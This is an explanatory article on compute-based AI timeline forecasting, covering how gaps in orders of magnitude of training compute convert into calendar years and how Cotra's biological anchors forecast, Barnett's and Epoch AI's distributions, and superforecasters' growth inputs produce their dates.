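# Converting orders of magnitude of required compute into calendar years

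## How many years does one order of magnitude of compute take?

Compute-based forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, most often AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasters first estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then the year when a developer will be able to afford that much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" has this structure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, calls the second step relatively straightforward, since there are trends to extrapolate. The arithmetic is short, but the same estimate of required computation can give a date six years away or thirty-four, depending on the growth rate used.

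### Training compute and factors of ten

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A computer runs a piece of data through the network, compares the prediction with the right answer, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that should improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of data, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an explainer from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. Multiplying that speed by the length of the training run gives the training compute in FLOP.

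One reason to count FLOP is that compute has a standard unit, while "data" and "algorithms" do not, as Epoch AI points out. Another is that, according to 80,000 Hours, each tenfold increase in training compute has historically brought a steady gain across many tasks. This pattern is empirical and nobody has derived it from first principles, but it explains the logarithmic scale. If going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP improves performance about as much as going from 10^25 to 10^26, then it is more useful to measure distance in tenfold steps than in FLOP.

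One order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of 10, so two OOM are a factor of 100 and three are a factor of 1,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, released in May 2020, and about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The ratio is about 67, and its base-10 logarithm is about 1.8, so the two models are about 1.8 OOM apart in training compute.

### Effective compute, requirement and gap

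Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer FLOP, and raw FLOP counts leave out this algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats it either as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability or as a rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. Forecasters want the first measure because it is already in units of compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives the simplest case, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves each year, so "effective compute" doubles every 12 months.

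Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a stated base year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) includes an early calculation of it. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying these factors implies that matching the models of 2018 with 2012 methods would have taken about 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 runs. Hernandez and Brown marked this as the more speculative part of their paper.

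The requirement is the effective compute at which a forecaster assumes the milestone arrives. The gap is the number of OOM between the largest training run at a given date and the requirement. The compute path plots the logarithm of available effective compute against the date, and its slope is growth in OOM per year. The forecast date is the date at which the path reaches the requirement.

Multiplying by a single efficiency gain assumes that a better method reduces the required compute by the same factor at every scale, which may not be true. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from its newsletter, discusses experiments that compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If much of algorithmic progress is like that, effective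 compute depends on the size of the training runs as well as the year, so no single multiplier is quite right.

### From a growth rate to years per OOM

Suppose compute grows by a factor g every year. After t years it has grown by g^t. It has grown tenfold when g^t = 10, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

years per OOM = 1 / log10(g).

If compute grows by a constant factor g each year, it takes G / log10(g) years to grow by G orders of magnitude. Some sources give a doubling time instead of an annual factor. A tenfold increase takes about 3.32 doublings, so the number of years per order of magnitude is 3.32 times the doubling time in years.

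| Growth per year (g) | OOM per year | Doubling time (months) | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.11 | 32 | 8.8 |
| 1.5x | 0.18 | 20.5 | 5.7 |
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 | 3.3 |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 12x | 1.08 | 3.3 | 0.93 |

The 5x row is close to the current growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at 5x a year. The two OpenAI models are 1.8 OOM and 2.8 years apart, or 1.5 years per OOM, which is between the 4x and 5x rows.

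The right-hand column falls unevenly. Going from 4x to 5x a year cuts about three months from the time per OOM, while going from 1.3x to 1.5x cuts three years. A small error in a fast growth rate therefore changes a forecast little, but a small error in a slow rate can shift it by decades over a large gap. Growth half as fast as 12x a year is about 3.5x a year, not 6x, because speed on this scale is the logarithm of the growth factor, and halving the logarithm means taking the square root.

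### What the growth is made of

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how hardware price-performance converts dollars into FLOP and algorithmic efficiency converts FLOP into performance. Effective compute therefore grows with spending, compute per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. These three factors multiply, so their growth rates in OOM per year add.

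80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows about 4x a year and that algorithmic progress makes each FLOP 3x more effective each year. Together, these increase effective compute 12x a year, or 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 OOM, so one OOM takes 0.93 years, about eleven months. 80,000 Hours also says that, on these trends, a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 becomes possible around 2028. This matches the rate above, since 300,000x is 5.5 OOM, which takes 5.1 years, and 5.1 years after GPT-4's release in March 2023 is the spring of 2028.

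Training compute grows roughly 4x a year, of which 80,000 Hours attributes 2.5x to larger budgets and the rest to faster chips and chips better adapted to AI work. Epoch AI likewise finds that most of the growth since 2010 came from increased spending. If budgets stayed at their present level, growth in effective compute would drop from 12x to 12 / 2.5 = 4.8x a year, and an OOM would take 1.5 years instead of 0.93. Raw training compute would grow only 1.6x a year, so an OOM of it would take 4.9 years.

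Pilz and colleagues cite a small-scale example in which the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper computation and better methods alone thus cut the cost by at least 2.3 OOM in four years, or about 1.7 years per OOM.

The figure of 1.5 years is probably too optimistic, though, because it assumes algorithmic progress stays at 3x a year even when budgets stop growing. Researchers need compute for experiments, and 80,000 Hours expects slower compute growth to slow algorithmic progress. Methods that help more at larger scales would also contribute less if training runs grew more slowly. If algorithmic progress fell to half its former speed (1.7x a year), one OOM would take 2.3 years.

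The 3x figure is itself uncertain. The newsletter piece on software progress gives a best guess of 10x a year, including gains from better data and later stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Epoch AI notes there that the underlying evidence is poor. Combining that interval with 4x growth in training compute gives 8x to 200x a year, so one OOM would take between five and thirteen months.

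A longer training run uses more FLOP on the same chips, so lengthening runs contributes to compute growth, but whether it needs its own factor depends on how one measures spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. They charged each run for the chip-hours it used, so the 2.4x already includes growth in run length. It is the product of about 1.2x from longer runs and 2x from everything else, so multiplying it by a further 1.2x would count run length twice.

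A breakdown of compute growth that leaves out money should include training time. For models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates yearly growth of 1.41x in chip speed, 1.69x in the number of chips and 1.53x in training time. The logarithms are 0.15, 0.23 and 0.18, so longer runs account for about a third of the total. (The product is 3.6x, somewhat below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measures directly, because many models lack data on some factors.) Training time also has the most obvious limit. A developer who waits can train on better chips with better methods, so Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing replaced it, compute would grow 2.4x a year and an OOM would take 2.7 years instead of 1.8. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

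### One gap, three dates

Take a gap of 6 OOM in effective compute, a factor of a million, and start the clock in January 2027.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to close 6 OOM | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 12x a year | 5.6 | mid-2032 |
| 3x a year | 12.6 | mid-2039 |
| 1.5x a year | 34 | early 2061 |

All three rows assume the same compute requirement for the milestone. The 12x row is the worked example above. The 3x row assumes that training runs stop getting bigger and only algorithmic progress continues. The 1.5x row uses roughly the rate that 80,000 Hours gives for physical compute if the supply of chip-making machines becomes the limit. That is a pessimistic rate for effective compute because it includes no algorithmic progress. Two people who agree on the requirement can therefore still be almost thirty years apart on the date. An error in the requirement also matters more when growth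 is slower, since one extra OOM adds eleven months in the top row and nearly six years in the bottom one.

### Two ways to get the conversion wrong

Mixing raw and effective compute is the more common mistake. If the 6 OOM gap is in effective compute and a forecaster divides it by the growth of raw training compute, 0.60 OOM a year, the result is 10 years instead of 5.6. The same mistake can affect the starting point. Cotra's requirement, for instance, assumes 2020 algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2026, after six years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year. Matching that model with 2020 algorithms would take 2.9 OOM more compute, or nearly 10^29 FLOP. A forecaster who compares the raw 10^26 FLOP with Cotra's requirement makes the gap 2.9 OOM too wide, which delays the forecast date by 2.7 years at 12x growth a year and by 16 years at 1.5x.

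Counting algorithmic progress twice makes the projected date too early. The mistake is easy to make because better software can be described in two equivalent ways. Tom Davidson's compute-centric report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, says that it lowers the compute required to train AGI or, equivalently, raises the effective compute available. If the requirement is held fixed, effective compute grows towards it at 1.08 OOM a year. If the requirement instead falls by 0.48 OOM a year while raw compute grows by 0.60, the gap closes at the same 1.08. Combining a falling requirement with growth in effective compute counts the 0.48 twice, so the gap appears to close at 1.56 OOM a year, and 6 OOM appear to take 3.9 years instead of 5.6.

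Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a 2023 forecasting tool, avoids counting algorithmic progress twice by fixing the compute requirement at 2023 algorithms and putting all later progress into effective FLOP. Double counting is harder to spot when the requirement and the growth path come from different sources. For example, someone may have recently lowered the requirement because training has become more efficient, while the growth path still includes every algorithmic gain since 2020. Anyone who restates a requirement in terms of 2026 algorithms has to restart the algorithmic multiplier at 1 in 2026.

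## How does uncertainty about the requirement become uncertainty about the date?

The worked examples used a gap of exactly 6 OOM. Nobody knows the requirement that precisely, so forecasters usually give a requirement distribution, which assigns probabilities to a range of possible requirements. Combining it with a compute path produces a date distribution, the probability that the milestone arrives by each year. This conversion is exact if the path is known.

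### The change of variable

Let R be the base-10 logarithm of the requirement and c(t) the height of the compute path at date t. The milestone has arrived by date t if R is at most c(t), which gives

P(arrival by t) = P(R ≤ c(t)) = F_R(c(t)),

where F_R(x) is the probability that the requirement is x or lower. To find the chance of arrival in any one year, differentiate this with the chain rule:

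density of dates at t = f_R(c(t)) × c'(t).

The first factor, f_R(c(t)), is the probability per OOM that the forecaster assigns to requirements near the level compute has reached at t. The second, c'(t), is how fast compute is growing at t, in OOM per year. Multiplying the two gives probability per year. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the requirement lies between 10^30 and 10^31 FLOP. If developers cross that range in one year, that year gets 20%. If they need two years, each gets about 10%. A year can therefore look likely because compute is passing through levels the forecaster considers plausible, or because compute is growing quickly.

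The formula works only if the path never falls, which is a reasonable assumption as long as developers do not lose chips or forget methods. R and c(t) must also be measured in FLOP using algorithms from the same base year.

If available compute levels off, any requirement above that level will never be met, so the probabilities across all dates will add up to less than 100%. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) put about 10% on requirements higher than any of her biological estimates. She assumed that in those cases transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, would not arrive this century.

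### Constant growth

The simplest case is when effective compute grows by the same number of OOMs every year. Suppose it grows by 1 OOM a year, and the gap at the start of 2027 is normally distributed with a mean of 6 OOM and a standard deviation of 2. Each OOM takes one year, so the wait is also normally distributed, with a mean of 6 years and a standard deviation of 2. The median date is the start of 2033. The 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 2.6 years, either side of the mean, from about mid-2030 to mid-2035.

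If the growth rate is halved to 0.5 OOM a year, the wait for any given requirement doubles. The median arrival date moves six years later, to the start of 2039. The 80% interval runs from late 2033 to early 2044, so it is ten years wide instead of five, although the forecaster is no less sure about the requirement. The chance of arrival by the start of 2035 drops from 84% to 16%. Around the median, the chance of arrival in any single year falls from about 20% to about 10%, because compute grows by only half an OOM in that time.

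A wide date distribution is weak evidence that its author is very unsure what the milestone requires, because the author may just expect slow growth.

### Medians carry over, means often do not

If available compute only rises, a higher requirement always means a later date, so percentiles of the requirement convert directly into percentiles of the date. The 10th percentile of the date is when available compute reaches the 10th percentile of the requirement. The same is true of the median and the 90th percentile, whatever the shape of the rise. A reader can therefore check a published forecast using those three percentiles of the requirement and a graph of available compute over time.

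The mean gap converts directly into the mean wait only if compute grows at a constant rate. If the gap is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 8 OOM, and compute grows by 1 OOM a year for six years and by half an OOM a year after that, the possible waits are 4, 6 and 10 years. The median wait is 6 years, which is also the time needed to close the median gap. The mean wait is 6.7 years, although the mean gap of 6 OOM takes only 6 years to close. The mean wait is longer because the slowdown in growth lengthens the wait for the largest gap and doesn't affect the other two.

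If compute grows at a constant rate, you can convert a standard deviation from orders of magnitude (OOM) to years by multiplying it by the years per OOM. If the growth rate changes, no single multiplier works, and a symmetric distribution over the requirement becomes a lopsided distribution over dates. The most likely date can also differ from the date at which compute reaches the most likely requirement, because the probability density at each date depends partly on how fast compute is growing then.

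If compute grows at a constant rate, multiplying the gap in orders of magnitude (OOM) by some factor multiplies every wait by the same factor. Epoch AI made such an adjustment in its 2023 interactive model. The method behind the model gives an upper bound on the requirement, so Epoch scaled its distribution towards 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 5/7 to put more weight on lower values. A requirement of 10^32 FLOP, 7 OOM above that point, became 10^30. This shortens the wait by 1.9 years if compute grows 12x a year, and by more than 11 years if it grows 1.5x a year.

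### Barnett's requirement distribution

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, published a distribution in 2023 for the compute that TAI would require. He centred it on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and gave it a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. His milestone was mainly economic, such as a year in which gross world product exceeds its previous peak by 30%. He gave perhaps a 15% chance that 10^29 FLOP would be enough. A normal distribution puts 16% below that level, which is one standard deviation below his centre, so a normal curve seems a fair reading of his view.

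Increasing compute by three orders of magnitude takes under 3 years at 12x a year and about 17 years at 1.5x a year. The table applies both rates to the whole distribution, starting from GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP, March 2023).

| Percentile | Requirement (FLOP, 2023 algorithms) | Date at 12x a year | Date at 1.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10^28.2 | late 2025 | 2039 |
| 50th | 10^32 | mid-2029 | 2061 |
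| 90th | 10^35.8 | start of 2033 | 2083 |

The requirement column spans 7.7 OOM, or a factor of about 50 million. Compute growth crosses that range within seven years at the fast rate but takes most of a working lifetime at the slow rate.

These are dates at which a developer could train the model, and Barnett's own dates were later. He expected TAI within about 15 years if nothing substantial delayed it. The distribution he plotted, which allowed for regulation, war and errors in his model, had a median of 2045. Part of the difference is the time between having the compute and seeing the effects. He guessed 3 to 9 months for the main stage of training, 6 to 12 months for fine-tuning and safety evaluation, and a further 1 to 3 years for deployment, or about two to five years in total. A fixed lag moves every percentile by the same amount, so it doesn't change the width of the distribution.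 Possible delays, such as strict regulation, lengthen the late side because nothing comparable brings the early dates forward.

A distribution "centred on 10^32 FLOP" is centred on the logarithm, so 10^32 is the median number of FLOP, not the mean. If the logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 OOM, the mean is about 10^42 FLOP, because a small chance of an enormous requirement pulls the average up. Someone who computed the gap from that mean would make it 10 OOM too wide, so any averaging has to be done on the log scale.

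### Levels that compute has already passed

At 12x a year, the 10th percentile of Barnett's distribution is already in the past. If the path has reached a level and the milestone has not arrived, the requirement must be higher, and the forecaster should cut away the probability at or below that level and rescale the rest so that it again adds up to 100%. For a level L passed without the milestone,

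P(R ≤ r, given R > L) = (F_R(r) − F_R(L)) / (1 − F_R(L)), for r above L.

In the earlier example, the gap has a mean of 6 OOM and a standard deviation of 2, and compute grows by 1 OOM a year. If the milestone has not arrived by the start of 2031, after 4 OOM of growth, the forecaster removes the 16% of the probability that lay below 4 OOM and divides the rest by 0.84. Those four years move the median by five months, from the start of 2033 to about May 2033, while the remaining wait to the median shrinks from 6 years to 2.4. The chance of arrival during 2031 rises from 15% to 18%, because the same slice of the original distribution is now a larger share of what is left.

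If compute grew 12x a year from GPT-4, it would reach about 10^29.4 FLOP by the start of 2027. If TAI has not arrived by then, ruling out the compute levels already reached removes about 19% of the probability in Barnett's distribution and moves the median from mid-2029 to early 2030. At 1.5x a year, compute grows by only 0.7 OOM over the same period, and ruling out those levels removes about 2%. Years without TAI are weaker evidence when compute grows slowly, because developers have ruled out fewer levels.

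Ruling out every compute level already reached is too severe in practice, because it assumes that the milestone follows immediately once enough compute exists. Developers may need months or years to find the right training setup and deploy the result. Barnett defined his requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before TAI, so under his definition, not having TAI a month after reaching a level is very little evidence that the level is too low.

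Cotra cut the low end more gradually. She gave roughly zero probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft II. She made no correction above 10^27 FLOP. In between, the correction weakened steadily on the log scale, which would leave a requirement of 10^25 FLOP with about half its earlier weight. Most of that range lay beyond anything a developer was known to have trained in 2020. She argued that AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million, and that companies would have spent far more if they had seen a large profit in doing so. This argument is reasonable for the low end, but it relies on companies recognising the opportunity. Few people in 2020 were confident about what a model a thousand times larger would do, so it makes sense that her correction fades out.

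The cut also affects how much to trust the reasoning behind a distribution. Cotra's requirement distribution combines several hypotheses about how much computation it took to produce human intelligence. One, the lifetime anchor, uses the computation a brain performs while growing to adulthood. The cut removed about 30% of the probability under this hypothesis and about 10% under another, which assumes that a model can learn from short tasks. The other hypotheses each lost less than 5%. Rescaling each distribution separately would hide these losses, and Cotra took them into account when she weighted the hypotheses. If two hypotheses start with equal weight and one keeps 70% of its probability while the other keeps all of it, their weights should become 41% and 59%.

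Epoch AI dropped the sharp threshold for this step and treated the arrival of TAI as a random event whose yearly rate increases with the size of training runs. The rate approximately doubles with each order of magnitude and reaches an average of one arrival a year when training runs match the requirement. Epoch AI then updated the probabilities of the possible requirements on eight years with runs of 10^17 FLOP, two years with 10^23 and one year with 10^25, all without TAI. Before rescaling, a requirement of 10^25 FLOP keeps about a fifth of its earlier probability, one of 10^28 keeps about four-fifths, and one of 10^32 keeps almost all of it. A sharp threshold at 10^25 would have ruled out every requirement just below that level and none just above it, which is hard to defend after only one year of runs that size.

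Whichever method a forecaster uses, they should apply it only to compute levels passed since the distribution was written. Someone who writes a requirement distribution in 2026 presumably knows that the models of 2025 did not reach the milestone, so cutting the compute levels of those models would count the same evidence twice.

### When growth is uncertain too

So far we have assumed that the growth path of compute is known and only the requirement is uncertain. Forecasters are also unsure about growth, and this uncertainty affects dates differently because the time needed is the remaining gap, in orders of magnitude, divided by the growth rate.

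For a gap of 6 OOM, growth of 1 OOM a year gives a wait of 6 years. Growth of 1.5 gives 4 years, and growth of 0.5 gives 12. The two errors in the growth rate are the same size, but one brings the date forward by two years and the other pushes it back by six. If the three rates are equally likely, the mean wait is 7.3 years even though mean growth is still 1 OOM a year. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The curve 1/g bends upwards, so the average of 1/g is greater than 1 divided by the average of g.)

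The range of possible dates can extend further after the central estimate than before it, even when the range of growth rates extends further above its central value than below. Epoch AI used a baseline of 0.4 OOM a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775, which extends more than twice as far above the baseline as below it. If algorithmic progress were the only source of growth, 6 OOM would take 15 years at the baseline rate, 7.7 years at the top of the interval and 24.6 years at the bottom. The range of dates would then extend 7.3 years before the central estimate and 9.6 years after it.

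Now combine both kinds of uncertainty. Keep the gap at 6 OOM with a standard deviation of 2, and let the growth rate be normally distributed too, with a mean of 1 OOM a year and a standard deviation of 0.25, independent of the gap. The milestone has arrived after t years if the gap is at most g × t. The difference between the gap and g × t is itself normally distributed, with mean 6 − t and variance 2² + (0.25t)², so

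P(arrival within t years) = Φ((t − 6) / √(4 + 0.0625t²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The median is still 6 years, because the numerator is zero there. The 80% interval was 3.4 to 8.6 years with known growth and is now 3.2 to 10.1. Uncertainty about growth has moved the early end by less than three months and the late end by about nineteen.

The term 0.25t explains the asymmetry. A persistent error in the growth rate accumulates, so it affects a three-year compute forecast only a little and a ten-year forecast a lot. After eight years it contributes 2 OOM of uncertainty, as much as the requirement does. Errors that vary independently from year to year partly cancel and accumulate only with the square root of time, so they matter much less in a long forecast than an error in the long-run rate.

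Errors in forecast growth can persist for years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on these forecasts, John Crox compared Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found that both Cotra and Davidson had underestimated yearly growth in effective compute. Correcting that error brings the dates forward, even though the forecasts have a longer tail on the late side. A longer late tail makes late surprises larger when they happen, but it doesn't make them more frequent.

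Treating the gap and growth as independent is also an assumption, and it affects the width of the date range. Suppose the gap is either 4 or 8 OOM and growth is either 0.8 or 1.2 OOM a year. If the larger gap goes with faster growth, the waits are 5 and 6.7 years. If it goes with slower growth, they are 3.3 and 10 years. Either pairing is arguable, since a hard problem may leave more inefficiency for researchers to remove, or the obstacles that raise the requirement may also slow research. Cotra partly allowed for such a link. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, her ceiling on algorithmic progress depends on the hypothesis about the requirement.

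When several inputs are uncertain, a formula soon becomes impractical, so forecasters use simulation. Epoch AI ran its model many times. For each run, it drew a requirement, growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms, and limits on some of them, then found the year when effective compute first exceeded the requirement. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs in which this has happened by then. This is the same calculation as F_R(c(t)), averaged over many possible paths for effective compute.

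The 10th percentile was 2025, the median 2029 and the 90th percentile 2084, so the range extends 55 years after the median but only four years before it. Some of this comes from uncertain growth rates and from limits on spending and algorithmic progress, which slow growth before compute reaches the higher requirements. The model gave a 57% chance of reaching the requirement by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. In the remaining 9% of simulations, compute did not reach the requirement this century. Those simulations have no date to average, which is another reason to summarise such a forecast by its percentiles. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that the probabilities up to 2100 added up to 100%. This in effect assumed that TAI would arrive this century, and would have raised the chance by 2030 from 57% to 63%.

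## How did the 2020 biological anchors forecast reach its dates, and what moved them later?

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050 for TAI. According to Epoch AI's summary, her calculation gave a 10% chance that a developer could afford the necessary training run by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and the probability didn't reach 90% until after 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

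Cotra based her compute requirements on six comparisons with biology. They range from the lifetime anchor (about 10^28 FLOP after her adjustments) to the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution (about 10^41). She put most of the weight on hypotheses between these two, which concern training a neural network as powerful as the brain. These differ mainly in "horizon length", which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. The combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra spent most of her time on that distribution and relatively little on forecasting growth. When she released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many of the inputs were not well established.

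### Three growth rates, each with a ceiling

Cotra separately projected FLOP per dollar, algorithmic progress, and spending on a single training run. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series on compute's role in such forecasts, describes each factor as a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first, then levels off at a ceiling.

Cotra's best guess is that a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys 10^24 FLOP. She assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and that this doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. After that, spending grows only as fast as GDP, at 3% a year. Algorithmic progress halves the compute required every two to three years, up to a total reduction of 1 to 5 orders of magnitude, depending on the biological hypothesis.

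The table converts these inputs to OOM per year, using a three-year halving time for algorithms.

| Factor | Before spending reaches the cap | After |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spending | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Algorithms | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total OOM per year | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Years per OOM | 2.7 | 4.3 |

With a two-year halving time for algorithms, the bottom row would be 2.4 and 3.5 years.

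The same inputs give the date of the cap. One per cent of US GDP was about $233 billion in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. If that amount grows 3% a year and spending doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025, spending reaches the cap in mid-2042, at about $440 billion for a single training run. Cotra's forecast therefore implied a slowdown in the early 2040s, after which each OOM would take about 60% longer. The slowdown is gradual because spending follows a logistic curve. In 2042 it would be about half the cap and still growing at about half its earlier rate.

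Cotra's projected spending also grows more slowly from 2025. A $1 billion training run that year would cost a thousand times as much as AlphaStar, a rise that had to happen in about five years. She thought unpublished runs might already cost up to eight times as much as published ones, but even from that higher starting point, spending would have had to grow 2.6x a year to reach $1 billion by 2025. From then on, it grows only 1.4x a year. She expected companies to increase spending rapidly while they caught up with what AI was already worth to them, then more slowly once training runs became a serious expense.

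Multiplying $1 billion by 4 × 10^17 gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Starting from there, the two growth rates give these dates for the central requirement under some of her hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Central requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | late 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | mid-2039 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | mid-2048 |
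| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 2059 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2077 |

These hand calculations use sharp corners instead of logistic curves and leave out algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025. Including that progress would bring the middle dates forward by about two years. The results are still close to hers. The medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the largest weight (30%) and lies near the middle of her range, gives a date four years before the computed median of 2052. Astral Codex Ten argues that the highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel, so dropping them barely changes the estimate.

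The other ceilings affect the later dates. For the medium-horizon hypothesis, algorithmic progress stops after 3 OOM, around 2055 at this rate, and each further OOM then takes 7.5 years. Around 2078, FLOP per dollar also reaches its ceiling, leaving only GDP growth, and each OOM takes 78 years. A forecaster who used Cotra's growth inputs but required a few OOM more compute than the evolution hypothesis would in effect be predicting that TAI never arrives.

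Cotra supported her spending cap by comparing AI with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each took around 0.5% of US GDP for about four years, and arguing that AI would be more valuable. For hardware, *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the improvements she thought could cut prices about 144-fold in 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3, chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6, and three kinds of saving from mature, large-scale production a factor of 2 each. At that rate, prices would halve every 2.8 years, close to the 2.5 she used. She called the hardware forecast the least robust part of her report, especially after 2040.

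In 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040. Among other changes, she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18. Her original estimate assumed an older chip, cloud rental prices and one-third utilisation. The newer chip was 2 to 3 times as powerful, large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than cloud rental prices, and utilisation had risen to about half. Together these differences would raise FLOP per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13.5, and she raised it by 9.5, or almost 1 OOM. In the hand calculation, this moves the medium-horizon date from 2048 to 2044, so it can account for about four of the ten years.

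### The same requirements with superforecasters' growth

Cotra's best guess gave an 18% chance of TAI by 2036, while her conservative assumptions gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. This range doesn't show how much of the disagreement is about the compute requirement and how much is about growth.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophic risks. Some questions covered hardware prices, spending on training and algorithmic efficiency, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model without changing her distribution for required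 compute.

| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10^17 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Halving time of compute price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance the compute is affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
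| Chance by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date of TAI | 2050 | about 2090 |

(Hadshar lists Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years. Cotra's own figure for 2025 to 2040 was two years, lengthening after that. With 2.5 years throughout, spending would reach the cap in 2047 instead of 2042.)

The growth inputs alone move the median by about forty years. Yet the superforecasters' growth rates don't look much slower than Cotra's.

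The rates add up to 0.30 OOM a year, or 3.4 years per OOM, compared with Cotra's 0.37 and 2.7. They include algorithmic progress nearly twice as fast as hers, but her ceiling on that progress stayed in the model. Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, algorithmic progress therefore reaches its 3 OOM limit by about 2041, and each OOM after that takes 9.2 years.

The difference in available compute by 2050 is about 3.7 OOM. Slower growth in spending accounts for 1.8 of this, a slower fall in prices for 1.2 and the lower starting level for another 1.2, while faster algorithmic progress offsets 0.5. The large contribution from spending growth agrees with Hadshar's finding that the doubling time of spending was the largest single driver. About a third of the shortfall comes from the lower starting level rather than from changes in growth rates.

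The XPT asked about efficiency on ImageNet, a narrow task on which Cotra expected faster progress than on TAI, so Hadshar also tried a slower rate. The output hardly changed, probably because of the ceiling. Any halving time below 2.5 years reaches the 3 OOM ceiling by 2050, so the exact rate makes little difference by then.

Cotra and the XPT superforecasters differ partly because they answered different questions. The XPT asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get. They do seem to disagree about spending. Cotra estimated what a company would eventually pay for a transformative model and worked backwards, whereas many superforecasters took current costs and applied a modest multiplier.

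Hadshar also ran the model at both ends of a 90% confidence interval around the superforecasters' medians. The most aggressive inputs gave a 32% chance by 2050 and a median of about 2065. The most conservative gave 7% and a median after 2100.

The superforecasters' inputs give about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 in Cotra's model, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%, so none of these dates is their own forecast. They presumably doubted her compute requirements, or doubted that meeting them would be enough to produce TAI.

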